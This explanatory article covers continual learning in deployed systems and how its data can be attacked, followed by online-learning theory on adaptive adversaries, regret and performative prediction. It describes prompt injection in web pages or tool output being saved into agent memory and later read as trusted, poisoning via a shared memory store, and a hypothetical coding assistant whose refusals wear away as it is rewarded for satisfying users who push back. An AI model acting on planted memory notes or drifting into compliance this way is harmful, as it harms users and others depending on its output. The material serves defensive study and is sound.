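# How learning systems that keep updating after deployment can be attacked and steered through their data

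## How systems learn after deployment, and who shapes their data

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is released, so its behaviour changes with experience. A shopping site may refit its recommendations every night to what people clicked that day. A chatbot may keep notes on the person it talks to, and a factory inspection camera may adjust to a new product on the line. The data come from outside the developer's organisation, from users, customers, strangers who write web pages, or other software. Whoever supplies the data has some influence over how the system changes, and can use it deliberately.

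Most AI systems have stopped learning before deployment. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output for a given input. Freezing stops the weights from changing. The developer, and perhaps a government institute, then tests the frozen model, and the developer releases that same model to the public. Improvements come in a new version, which goes through the sequence again.

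The essay's running example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. If its weights are frozen, CodeBot keeps making the same mistake on a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. A version that learns in use updates its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. This may well fix the mistake, but by month six programmers are using a different model from the one the evaluators tested.

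### The update loop

One line of notation covers all such systems. Write θ(t), "theta at step t", for whatever part of the system can change. At step t the system acts: it labels an image, answers a question, sets a price. The environment, meaning everything outside the system that produces its inputs and feedback, returns some data z(t). An update rule U turns the current model and the new data into the next model:

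θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), z(t))

For a frozen model, U returns θ(t) regardless of the data. A step may last a fraction of a second or a week. The data z(t) may depend on θ(t), because people can only click on what the system shows them.

A navigation app makes a convenient toy case. Let θ be its estimate, in minutes, of how long a certain road takes, and let each new trip move the estimate a tenth of the way towards the measured time:

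θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 × (z(t) − θ(t))

If the estimate is 20 minutes and a driver takes 30, the estimate rises by 0.1 of the difference, to 21. The developer chose the starting estimate and the fraction 0.1, and can still change the fraction after release. The measurements come from the drivers.

An evaluation before release tests the initial system, θ(0), but users interact with its updated versions, θ(1), θ(2) and so on. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that testers should study the whole trajectory.

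### Where the learning is kept

The changing part θ can be the context, an external store or the weights, and Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning by which of these changes.

The context is the text a language model can use during one session, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. For example, if a ChatGPT user explains in their second message that "the client" is a hospital, the model can use that information when answering the third. The model's weights don't change, so a new chat starts without that information unless the system has some further memory.

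An external store is a file, a database or a set of notes that the system writes to and reads back later, again with fixed weights. ChatGPT's memory is the example most people will know, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its history. When it launched in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process called dreaming has also gone through past chats and written up what looks useful. A more capable version followed in 2026. After a trip to Singapore, for instance, the process rewrites the note about it in the past tense. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored. Saving memories without a request also creates a security risk, because any text that gets into the chat history could in principle be stored.

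Weight learning changes the model itself. Morph, which sells models for AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as editing files), offers it as a weekly service. Morph scores records of what a customer's agents did, trains the model further, and releases a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, if the checkpoint passes the customer's own tests. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

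Updating a model through frequent checkpoints is arguably still the old sequence of training, testing and release, only faster. The model stays frozen between checkpoints, and new data still leads to a release only after a test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for weights that change while the model serves users, and excludes memory. Someone who wants to steer the system cares less about the label than about whether the updated weights, θ(t+1), depend on data they can supply, how long the effect takes to arrive, and which checks lie on the way.

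Where a system stores what it learns affects how easily developers can undo a harmful update. They can find and delete a harmful document in a store, but a harmful pattern in the weights can't be located in the same way, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing it to a kind of brain surgery that nobody can yet do reliably. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but loses every good update made since. The weights also hold the model's safety training, which isn't separate from everything else it learned, so learning during use can weaken its refusals along with other earlier behavior. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, expresses most concern about updates that nobody can read and that can move the system arbitrarily far from the version developers tested.

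### Who receives the update

An update can be discarded after one answer, kept for one user, or applied to every user, and where it is stored does not determine which. Even a change to the model's weights can be temporary. Test-time training means taking gradient steps (small corrections to the weights that reduce an error) during inference. In some forms of it, the program adjusts the model to a single input, answers, and then restores the original weights.

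A discarded update can harm only people who rely on that answer. Often they also supplied the data, so any damage is self-inflicted. Agents that read material from strangers are the exception. If an assistant summarises a web page that contains hidden instructions, the page's author supplies the data and the user suffers any harm, though only until the session ends.

Private updates last longer. ChatGPT's memory, for example, is tied to the account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) specify that when people switch between two accounts on one phone, a feature introduced on 30 October, each account keeps its own chats and memory. An attacker therefore has to get text into a particular person's sessions, and affects only that person. But one person's memory may hold very little on a given subject, so a single planted note can be most of what the system has to rely on.

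When an update is shared, one person's data change what other people receive. Claude Managed Agents, a service on which companies run agents built on the Claude models, allows both shared and per-user updates. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as files, with companies able to set who may write to which. A company might let agents read a store for the whole organisation but write only to a separate store for each user. An attacker who fools one agent in that set-up spoils one user's notes. If the agents can also write to the common store, all of them can read the bad note. Anthropic logs which agent and session each memory came from and lets developers roll a store back, but this helps only after somebody has noticed the problem.

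Companies still have a strong reason to pool what their agents learn. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reads across sessions for recurring mistakes and shared preferences that no single agent could detect. It can rewrite the memory automatically or hold the changes for a person to review. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found in its own tests that completion rates were about six times higher with dreaming.

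Data that reaches many users does not necessarily affect each of them strongly. When a developer trains shared weights on everyone's data, one contributor's examples mix with all the others before the weights change, so an attacker may need a great many examples. Text in a shared store is not diluted this way, because every session that retrieves a sentence receives all of it.

### Four kinds of environment

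The same update rule can be harmless or dangerous depending on how z(t) comes about.

An indifferent environment produces data that does not depend on the learner. Weather is the clearest example. Industrial machinery comes close, and continual learning has a good record there. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch that covered 25 product configurations over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting older ones still in production, and the factory could not keep all its old sensor data for retraining. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Nobody in this setting gains by misleading the model, but its predictions can still change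 the data. If engineers prevent a failure by servicing a machine that the model flagged, the next batch of data contains one fewer breakdown.

In a reactive environment, people respond to what the system does but aren't trying to influence it. When the navigation app shows 20 minutes for a road, drivers crowd onto it and the trip takes 30. The app then raises its estimate and the drivers leave again. Much commercial feedback works this way. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), lists recommenders that observe engagement, ride-sharing platforms that track completed rides and coding assistants that measure how often users accept a suggestion. Each of these measurements depends partly on the system's last choice.

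Users' reactions alone can do harm, even when no one is attacking the system. Suppose CodeBot refuses a security-related request, and the programmer replies that the work is a legitimate penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Usually this is true. But if the update rule rewards satisfied users, thousands of such exchanges teach the model to comply when users push back, and its refusals weaken. This scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is hypothetical, but it requires nothing unusual.

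In a hostile environment, someone supplies data to damage or misdirect the learner. A resident who wants less traffic outside their house might send the navigation app false reports of one-hour trips. Screening for this is harder than in ordinary training, where the developer can filter the whole dataset at once. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the concern that an attacker can present bad examples to a learning agent one by one, each unremarkable alone.

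A strategic environment contains an agent that has a model of the update rule and plans several steps ahead for its own benefit. The agent may not want to harm the learner, and it doesn't have to lie. Suppose a delivery firm wants the 20-minute road to itself at five o'clock, and knows that the app diverts drivers once the estimate passes 30. The firm sends three vans along the road at a third of the normal speed, so that each takes 60 minutes, and the estimate rises from 20 to 24, then 27.6, then 30.8. The app then sends other drivers elsewhere, and if the firm's own drivers switch the app off, hardly anyone is left on the road to correct the estimate. Every measurement was true, so a check for false data would have found nothing.

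These categories describe the source of the data, and one system can receive data from all of them within hours. A hostile party who knows the update rule is also strategic, and far more dangerous than one who only sends junk data. The categories still need separate treatment because the remedies differ. More data helps a learner when the source is indifferent, but it may only give a strategic source more opportunities to influence the learner.

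### Poisoning and evasion

Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a trained model fail. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may cause an image classifier to label it as a speed limit sign. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and using one is called an evasion attack. The attack doesn't change the model, so it still labels ordinary stop signs correctly afterwards.

Poisoning is supplying data to change what the learner becomes. Let f(θ, x) be the output of model θ on input x, and let U(θ, z) be the model after it updates on data z. An evasion attacker looks for an x that makes f(θ, x) wrong, while a poisoner looks for a z that makes f(U(θ, z), x′) wrong, where x′ is a later input that may well be innocent and come from someone else. The harm can occur long after the poisoner has left. A frozen model can't be poisoned this way after release, because z doesn't change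 θ.

Whether a text is an evasion attack or a poisoning attack depends on the system that reads it. Prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a language model will process, is usually considered a way of fooling a model once. But *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to Anthropic's service, warns that memory stores come with write access by default. An instruction planted in a web page or a tool's output can therefore end up in the store, where later sessions read it as trusted memory. A page that is an evasion attack against an agent without a memory can be a poisoning attack against one that takes notes.

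### What is in use in 2026

Practically every chatbot learns in context, and stored memory has become routine. OpenAI built the newest version of its memory for hundreds of millions of users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. On its platform for company agents, Anthropic released memory as a public beta, and it released the pooling process as a research preview in May 2026. Continual learning has also reached ordinary industrial software. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) covers a June release from MVTec, a maker of machine-vision programs, that adapts to changing production lines.

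Weight learning from live use is harder to place. Pacchiardi and colleagues class it as research, which fits the big general-purpose chatbots but undersells the coding market, where Cursor and Morph already sell models that they retrain on a cycle of hours or days. These services collect data in batches and test each checkpoint before release. Methods that skip the pause are mostly still experiments:

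- *Self-Adapting Language Models* presents SEAL, in which a model writes its own training examples from a new input and then undergoes lasting weight changes on them.
- OpenClaw-RL updates an agent's weights from user and environment feedback without interrupting the conversation, as Neurohive's *OpenClaw-RL* explains.
- TTT-E2E changes weights at test time to cope with very long inputs, and S&P Global (2026) judged in February that this may be a more viable path towards continual learning.

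The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old abilities as it acquires new ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites some evidence that the problem is worse in larger language models. It does not seem to have deterred investors. On 16 November 2026, Wheatley's *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems* reported the funding of a company whose whole offer is systems that improve themselves over time.

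## Why guarantees for independent samples fail when the data source responds

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from one fixed distribution and doesn't depend on the other examples or on what the learner did earlier. This is a fair approximation for a classifier trained on shuffled photographs. The assumption fails once z(t) depends on θ(t), as in the reactive environments described earlier. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, give the example of a trading system whose predictions influence other traders, who then move the prices that the system observes.

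The assumption of independent samples lets a developer use past error to predict future error. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 3 per cent of 1,000 new emails that a tester picked at random. Its error rate on later emails from the same source will very probably be between 2 and 4 per cent. With 100,000 test emails, a hundred times as many, the range is ten times narrower, between 2.9 and 3.1 per cent.

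Training complicates this, because a learner picks one rule out of many and some rules will fit the sample by luck. The estimate therefore has to be good for every candidate rule at once. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, give the classical answer. To get every rule's error right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of samples proportional to

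(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Nobody has to know the distribution for this to work, but it has to stay put.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose a learner must find a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, such as the sensor reading at which a machine needs repair. Points below the cut-off are labelled 0, and all others are labelled 1. In each round the learner sees a point, predicts its label and then finds out the true label.

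The cut-off is easy to learn from random points. After 1,000 of them, it must lie between the highest point labelled 0 and the lowest point labelled 1. Each of these two points is on average about a thousandth of the line's length from the cut-off, so the gap between them covers about 0.2 per cent of the line. A new random point lands in the gap about once in 500 rounds, and a learner that places the cut-off in the middle of the gap gets only a quarter of those points wrong. Over the 1,000 rounds, it makes about three mistakes.

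An adaptive adversary is a data source that chooses its next move after seeing what the learner has done. If it supplies the points, it can send the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie, wait for the prediction, and announce the opposite label. The first point is 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers 0, which puts the cut-off above 0.5. The next point is then 0.75. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary answers 1, which puts the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.75. The learner is wrong every time, yet some cut-off always fits all the labels so far. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 mistakes, while a rule with the right cut-off would have made none.

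Ten rounds of this attack shrink the region of doubt to under 0.1 per cent of the line, which is smaller than a thousand random points would leave it. The learner therefore has plenty of information, and it would score very well on a test using random data. It fails against the attack because every question falls in the small region where it still has to guess.

The attack works even if the adversary doesn't make up the cut-off as it goes along. If there is a real cut-off that the adversary knows, and the learner predicts with a different one, the adversary can send a point between the two, which the learner will get wrong, and label it truthfully. Randomising its predictions helps the learner only somewhat, because an adversary that knows the probability of each prediction can announce the less likely label and still force a mistake at least half the time on average.

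Finite precision limits how many mistakes the attack can force. As Daga and Ramu (2026) recall in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, an adversary facing c possible cut-offs can force up to log₂ c mistakes, rounded down. For a million possible cut-offs, the limit is 19 mistakes, too few to seriously harm most systems. A learner that randomises makes about half as many.

Preparing for the worst case can also lead to more mistakes on ordinary data. Daga and Ramu compared two learners on rules that give the label 1 to points inside some interval of a line with 4,095 points. The first makes at most 22 mistakes, which is the best possible worst case. The second waits for a point labelled 1 and then searches for both ends of the interval, and an adversary can force it to make 23 mistakes. On random data, the first learner averaged 10.96 mistakes and the second averaged 8.04.

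### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A cut-off rule can give a single point either label, but with two points, no cut-off gives the left one the label 1 and the right one the label 0. Cut-offs therefore have a VC dimension of 1, so the formula above gives modest sample sizes.

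The Littlestone dimension allows each question to depend on the earlier answers. The questions form a tree with one point at the top and two below it, one to ask about if the first label was 0 and the other if it was 1, and so on downwards. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path fits some rule in the class. For cut-offs, the tree can have 1/2 at the top, 1/4 and 3/4 beneath it, and then the eighths. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) contains the short proof that every path fits some cut-off, however deep the tree goes, so the dimension is infinite. The pair of labels that no cut-off can produce never comes up, because after a label of 1 at 1/2, all later points on the path lie to the left of 1/2.

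If the class has finite Littlestone dimension d and one of its rules is always right, Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm makes at most d mistakes. It keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. When a new point arrives, it groups these rules by the label they would give and predicts the label whose group has the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension d, since joining their trees under the new point would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore leaves a set of rules with a smaller dimension. After d mistakes, the remaining rules agree on every point, so the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

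A class of rules with finite VC dimension can be learned from i.i.d. data, but if an unrestricted adversary chooses the data, the class must also have finite Littlestone dimension. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, call the classes that meet this stricter condition somewhat contrived. One of their examples is the class of rules that label at most k points as 1, which has Littlestone dimension k.

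On a real computer every class is finite, and its Littlestone dimension is at most log₂ of the number of rules in it. This gives a useful mistake bound for the single cut-off but for few other classes. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the bound is 16 billion mistakes, which is too high to be a practical guarantee.

### When a random sample stays representative

Learning from only a random sample of the incoming data can fail to protect a system when the adversary sees which records the sampler keeps. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) describes an attack in which the adversary sends numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5, and the sampler keeps each with a fixed probability. Whenever the sampler keeps a number, the adversary sends only larger numbers from then on, and whenever the sampler discards one, the adversary sends only smaller numbers.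 Every new number is therefore larger than all those kept and smaller than all those discarded, so the sample ends up containing exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. If the sampler kept 100 out of 10,000, the sample's median would be about the 50th smallest number, while the true median would be about the 5,000th.

The attack halves the available range with each record, so a stream of 10,000 records needs numbers with thousands of binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call it theoretical for this reason, and they proved that sampling is safe on coarser data. Suppose the developer cares about |R| different subsets of the data and wants the sample to match the stream on all of them to within ε. A sampler that maintains a uniform sample of fixed size achieves this with probability 1 − δ if it keeps

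2 (ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

records. The formula resembles the one for independent data, with ln|R| in place of the VC dimension. Take a navigation app that records trip times on a scale of a million values, and wants to know what share of trips falls below each value, to within 5 percentage points and with 99 per cent confidence. About 15,300 records are enough, however long the stream is and whatever the adversary sends.

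Alon and colleagues later showed that a sample whose size doesn't grow with the stream can stay representative if and only if the class of subsets has finite Littlestone dimension. The size needed is again proportional to (d + log(1/δ)) / ε², where d is now the Littlestone dimension.

These results guarantee only that the sample represents the stream. If a tenth of the trips in the stream are fake, about a tenth of a representative sample will be fake too.

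### Adversaries that cannot aim exactly

The midpoint attack has to hit a target that halves in size every round. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) studies an adversary with less precise control over where each point lands. In each round, the adversary uses everything it has seen so far to choose a distribution, and the next point is drawn at random from it. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it gives no region more than 1/σ times its probability under uniform sampling. At σ = 1 the adversary can only sample uniformly, and as σ approaches 0 it can place the point almost exactly where it wants.

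In the threshold game with σ = 0.01, the adversary can land a point in the region of doubt with probability at most 20 per cent when the region covers 0.2 per cent of the line, and at most 0.2 per cent when it covers 0.002 per cent. If the learner guesses the middle of the region, each mistake the adversary forces at least halves the region, which makes the next mistake harder to force.

Haghtalab and colleagues proved that under this restriction finite VC dimension is again enough. Over T rounds, the learner's extra mistakes compared with the best rule in the class grow roughly as √(T d ln(T/(dσ))), where d is the VC dimension, and no learner can do much better. For each round, their proof takes a batch of somewhat more than 1/σ independent uniform draws. The cap on concentration lets the proof couple these draws to the adversary's point so that the point is almost always one of them. If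 the adversary's points crowd into a small region, uniform draws must have crowded there too, and elementary probability shows how rarely that happens.

The bound depends on σ only through a logarithm. Reducing σ from 1/100 to 1/10,000 lets the adversary concentrate its examples a hundred times more tightly but only doubles ln(1/σ). This bound assumes that the learner knows the baseline distribution, which in practice means knowing what normal data look like. Voitovych and colleagues give an efficient method that doesn't need this knowledge. In every round it adds fresh random noise to the score of each past example and picks the rule that then fits best, so that a single flipped label can't swing the choice. Its extra mistakes grow roughly as d√(T/σ), so the same change in σ multiplies the bound by ten. Better algorithms won't remove most of this increase. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression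 with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) proves that every method for predicting numbers has a similar square-root dependence when the baseline is unknown.

Blanchard and Kpotufe showed that learning depends more generally on how much probability the adversary can put on the regions where the candidate rules disagree, so uniform blur isn't strictly necessary. They also found that for linear classifiers, watching the learner doesn't help the adversary make learning impossible, though it may slow the learning down.

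How precisely an attacker can control the data depends on how the data enter the system. Someone who drives along a road to influence a navigation app can't control the trip time to the microsecond, but someone who writes a web page for an agent to read controls every character.

### Regret and the data that would have been different

The extra mistakes in these bounds have a name, regret. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

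regret = Σ loss(learner, t) − min over f of Σ loss(f, t)

where t runs over the T rounds and f over the rules in the class. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero, and learning theorists count the problem as learnable. For a class with finite Littlestone dimension d, Alon and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret grows as √(dT), even when no rule in the class fits the data perfectly.

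Both sums in the formula use the data that arrived while the learner was making its own choices, so a bad policy can have zero regret. Suppose a news site chooses each day between a sensational front page and a sober one. Readers stay away the day after a sensational page, whatever the site runs, and come back the day after a sober one. Each day without readers counts as a loss of 1. A site that always runs the sensational page loses 1 every day after the first, while a site that always runs the sober page loses nothing. The sensational site's regret is still zero, because on each losing day the readers had already gone and a sober page would have lost 1 as well.

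Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that standard regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. It compares the learner with an impossible alternative, in which the environment reacts to what the learner actually did while the learner secretly did something else. An algorithm can even score well by making all its alternatives look equally bad. They proposed policy regret, which lets the environment react to the alternative too:

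policy regret = E[Σ f(t; X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f(t; y, …, y)

Here f(t; …) is the loss in round t given all actions up to then, the X's are the learner's actions, y is one action repeated in every round, and E is the average over the learner's random choices. The news site's policy regret is T − 1. A reaction in which a model's own predictions change later data is called performativity, and it has its own theory.

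No learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Any learner takes some action y in the first round with probability p > 0. An adversary can assign zero loss to every action in that round, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and zero otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while repeating any other action from the start would have incurred no loss. Standard regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

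An adversary who knows the algorithm can also do lasting damage without setting a trap on the first move. EXP3, a popular method for choosing repeatedly among several options, assigns each option a probability and updates it based on results. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that runs the same calculation and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. EXP3 then drifts towards choosing uniformly at random and keeps incurring losses at a steady rate, although sticking with any one option would have led to very little loss per round in the long run.

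Guarantees become possible again if the adversary forgets. Suppose its reactions depend only on the learner's last m actions. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary algorithm and make it hold each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, before it sees the average loss and updates once. Only the first m rounds of each batch still carry the effects of the previous action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the slowed version has policy regret of at most

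τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the ordinary regret from learning, over fewer and longer rounds. The second covers the rounds after each switch, and the third covers an unfinished last batch. Suppose R(J) is √J, the adversary remembers one round, and T is a million. Batches of 100 rounds then give a bound of 20,100, or about 2 per cent of the rounds. In general, the bound grows as T^(2/3) for a choice among k options, compared with √T for standard regret. The technique also covers stricter measures such as swap regret, which compares the learner's result with what it would have been had the learner replaced one action with another wherever it occurred.

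The guarantee requires the learner to update less often, and it helps only if the effects of past events on the environment fade. Bored readers may return in a day or two, but a customer who closes an account may never return, and a false note in a shared memory stays there until somebody deletes it.

### Low average error and a single disaster

A learner's average regret can fall while its total regret grows. If its regret over T rounds is √T, it makes 100 excess mistakes in 10,000 rounds, a rate of 1 per cent, and 1,000 in a million rounds, a rate of 0.1 per cent. A growing total is acceptable for film recommendations, but much less so for an agent that can transfer money or delete a database.

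The UK AI Security Institute raises this problem in its research agenda. The institute's *Learning Theory* notes that online training, which keeps training a system on the situations it meets, limits only the average error, so single errors can still occur. Some proposed methods for supervising AI systems also aim for honesty in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000, a system that answers a million questions a day can fail 100 times a day, and the fraction alone doesn't limit how much damage each failure does.

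An attacker who searches for errors can also push the failure rate far above ε. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a frozen image classifier with an error rate of 2 per cent and an attacker with 10,000 attempts. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 50 tries, then resubmits that image for all the remaining attempts, raising the error rate to 99.51 per cent. The classifier could meet every one of these images in normal use, so the attack works purely by breaking independence. To keep the error rate under this attack below 5 per cent, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000.

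Goodfellow argues that a deployed model should keep changing rather than be frozen, so that an attacker who finds one mistake can't exploit it indefinitely. This argument for continual learning has merit, but the midpoint attack complicates it, because in that attack the learner corrects every mistake and the adversary still finds a new one. Goodfellow also concedes that developers can't yet verify in advance that a training algorithm will keep producing reliable updates.

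Standard theory adds the payoffs from each round, but this does not work when one mistake can be irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs. A 99.9 per cent chance of safety per round leaves a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds, and almost no chance over 10,000. Learning by trial and error is hopeless here because any untried action might be fatal, so they let the learner ask a mentor what to do.

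In the worst case, a learner that can ask a mentor for help provably either keeps querying at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite Littlestone dimension, or from one with finite VC dimension while the inputs are σ-smooth, the learner can do nearly as well as the mentor in total while querying at a rate that falls towards zero. The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible. The result also requires that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor follows one fixed policy. The guarantee would fail if an attacker could answer in the mentor's place.

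AISI lists a more general version as an open problem. It asks for an algorithm that keeps regret low even when the environment contains irreversible traps and matches none of the learner's hypotheses, with password-guessing games as the test case. It also asks whether developers can restrict what a system can do when the guarantee fails.

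## Retraining on data the model has influenced

When a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of defaulting, it charges them more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank later trains on an outcome that its own prediction helped cause. This can happen without anyone trying to mislead anyone. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the standard mathematical treatment of such feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which focuses on where a model ends up if its developer keeps retraining it on data it has influenced.

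Their main device is the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Under the i.i.d. assumption, D(θ) would be the same for every θ. Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[loss(z; θ)] for z drawn from D(θ(t))

Suppose the navigation app shows an estimate of θ minutes for a road, and the trip then takes 40 − θ/2 minutes because a longer estimate keeps drivers away. If the developer starts at 20 and resets the estimate each night to that day's travel time, the estimates are 20, 30, 25, 27.5, 26.25 and so on, settling at about 26.7 minutes, where the estimate matches the travel time.

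### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce:

- stable: θ_S minimises E[loss(z; θ)] for z drawn from D(θ_S)
- optimal: θ_O minimises E[loss(z; θ)] for z drawn from D(θ)

The data stay fixed during the search for the best θ in the first line, but change with θ in the second. The optimal model corresponds to the choice of a leader who anticipates the population's response.

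In the road example, the stable estimate is also the optimal one, because it is exactly right. The two differ when the model can affect how predictable the outcomes are. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points. Retraining leads to a forecast of 75 per cent, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal forecast is 83.3 per cent, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

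"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error. A bank could lower its error by pushing borrowers who might have repaid into certain default, which would badly hurt them.

Each round of retraining takes the latest data as given, so retraining doesn't search for the optimal model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a developer can check whether a deployed model is stable using data from that model alone, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how the population would react to every other model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is sufficiently curved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Without such conditions, a stable model can be the worst possible choice.

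### When retraining settles down

The convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues involves three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model, measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model changes. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a high γ means the loss rises steeply away from the best model.

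Suppose two models differ by 1. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. In a bowl with curvature γ, that moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and leads to a single stable point, if

ε < γ/β

If εβ/γ is 0.5, for example, ten retrainings reduce the distance to the stable point about a thousandfold.

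For squared error on the road time, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The app above has ε = 0.5. If drivers react more strongly and the trip takes 54 − 1.2θ minutes, the estimates are 20, 30, 18, 32.4, 15.1 and so on, swinging wider each time. If the app moved its estimate only a tenth of the way toward the new trip time at each update, it would settle at about 24.5 minutes. But when feedback reinforces itself, so that each extra unit predicted adds more than one unit to the outcome, small steps only slow the divergence.

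The condition also fails when a small change in the prediction can abruptly change the data. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Institutions create such abrupt changes whenever they act on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students become much more likely to graduate once their predicted chance of graduating falls below the level that triggers extra help.

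A better search algorithm generally won't overcome this limit on finding a single stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding such a model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists think that problem is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm.

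Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by keeping all the models produced so far and choosing one at random for each prediction. If the models come from a learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the mixture becomes stable however the population reacts. Such regret bounds hold even against an adaptive adversary, and a population that responds to the model is a special case of an adaptive adversary. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, fitting each model to all past data instead of only the latest round brings the predictions close to one half.

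This can take many releases. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Their faster method needs a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. That could suit a small credit model, but hardly a network with billions of weights.

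Stability of this kind shares the weakness of ordinary regret, so the news site that runs a sensational page every day counts as stable.

### Feedback stronger than the signal

On a large platform, the model's influence on the data may be greater than that of anything it is trying to measure. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied this case with the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, f*, and partly on the prediction f, because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently. On average it is αf* + bf, where α is the strength of the quality signal and b the strength of the feedback. (Hardt writes β for b.) The developer fits each new model by squared error plus a penalty δf² on large predictions. The update rule is then

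f(t+1) = (αf* + b f(t)) / (1 + δ)

With α = 1 and a first model that predicts zero for everything, each later model is a multiple of f*:

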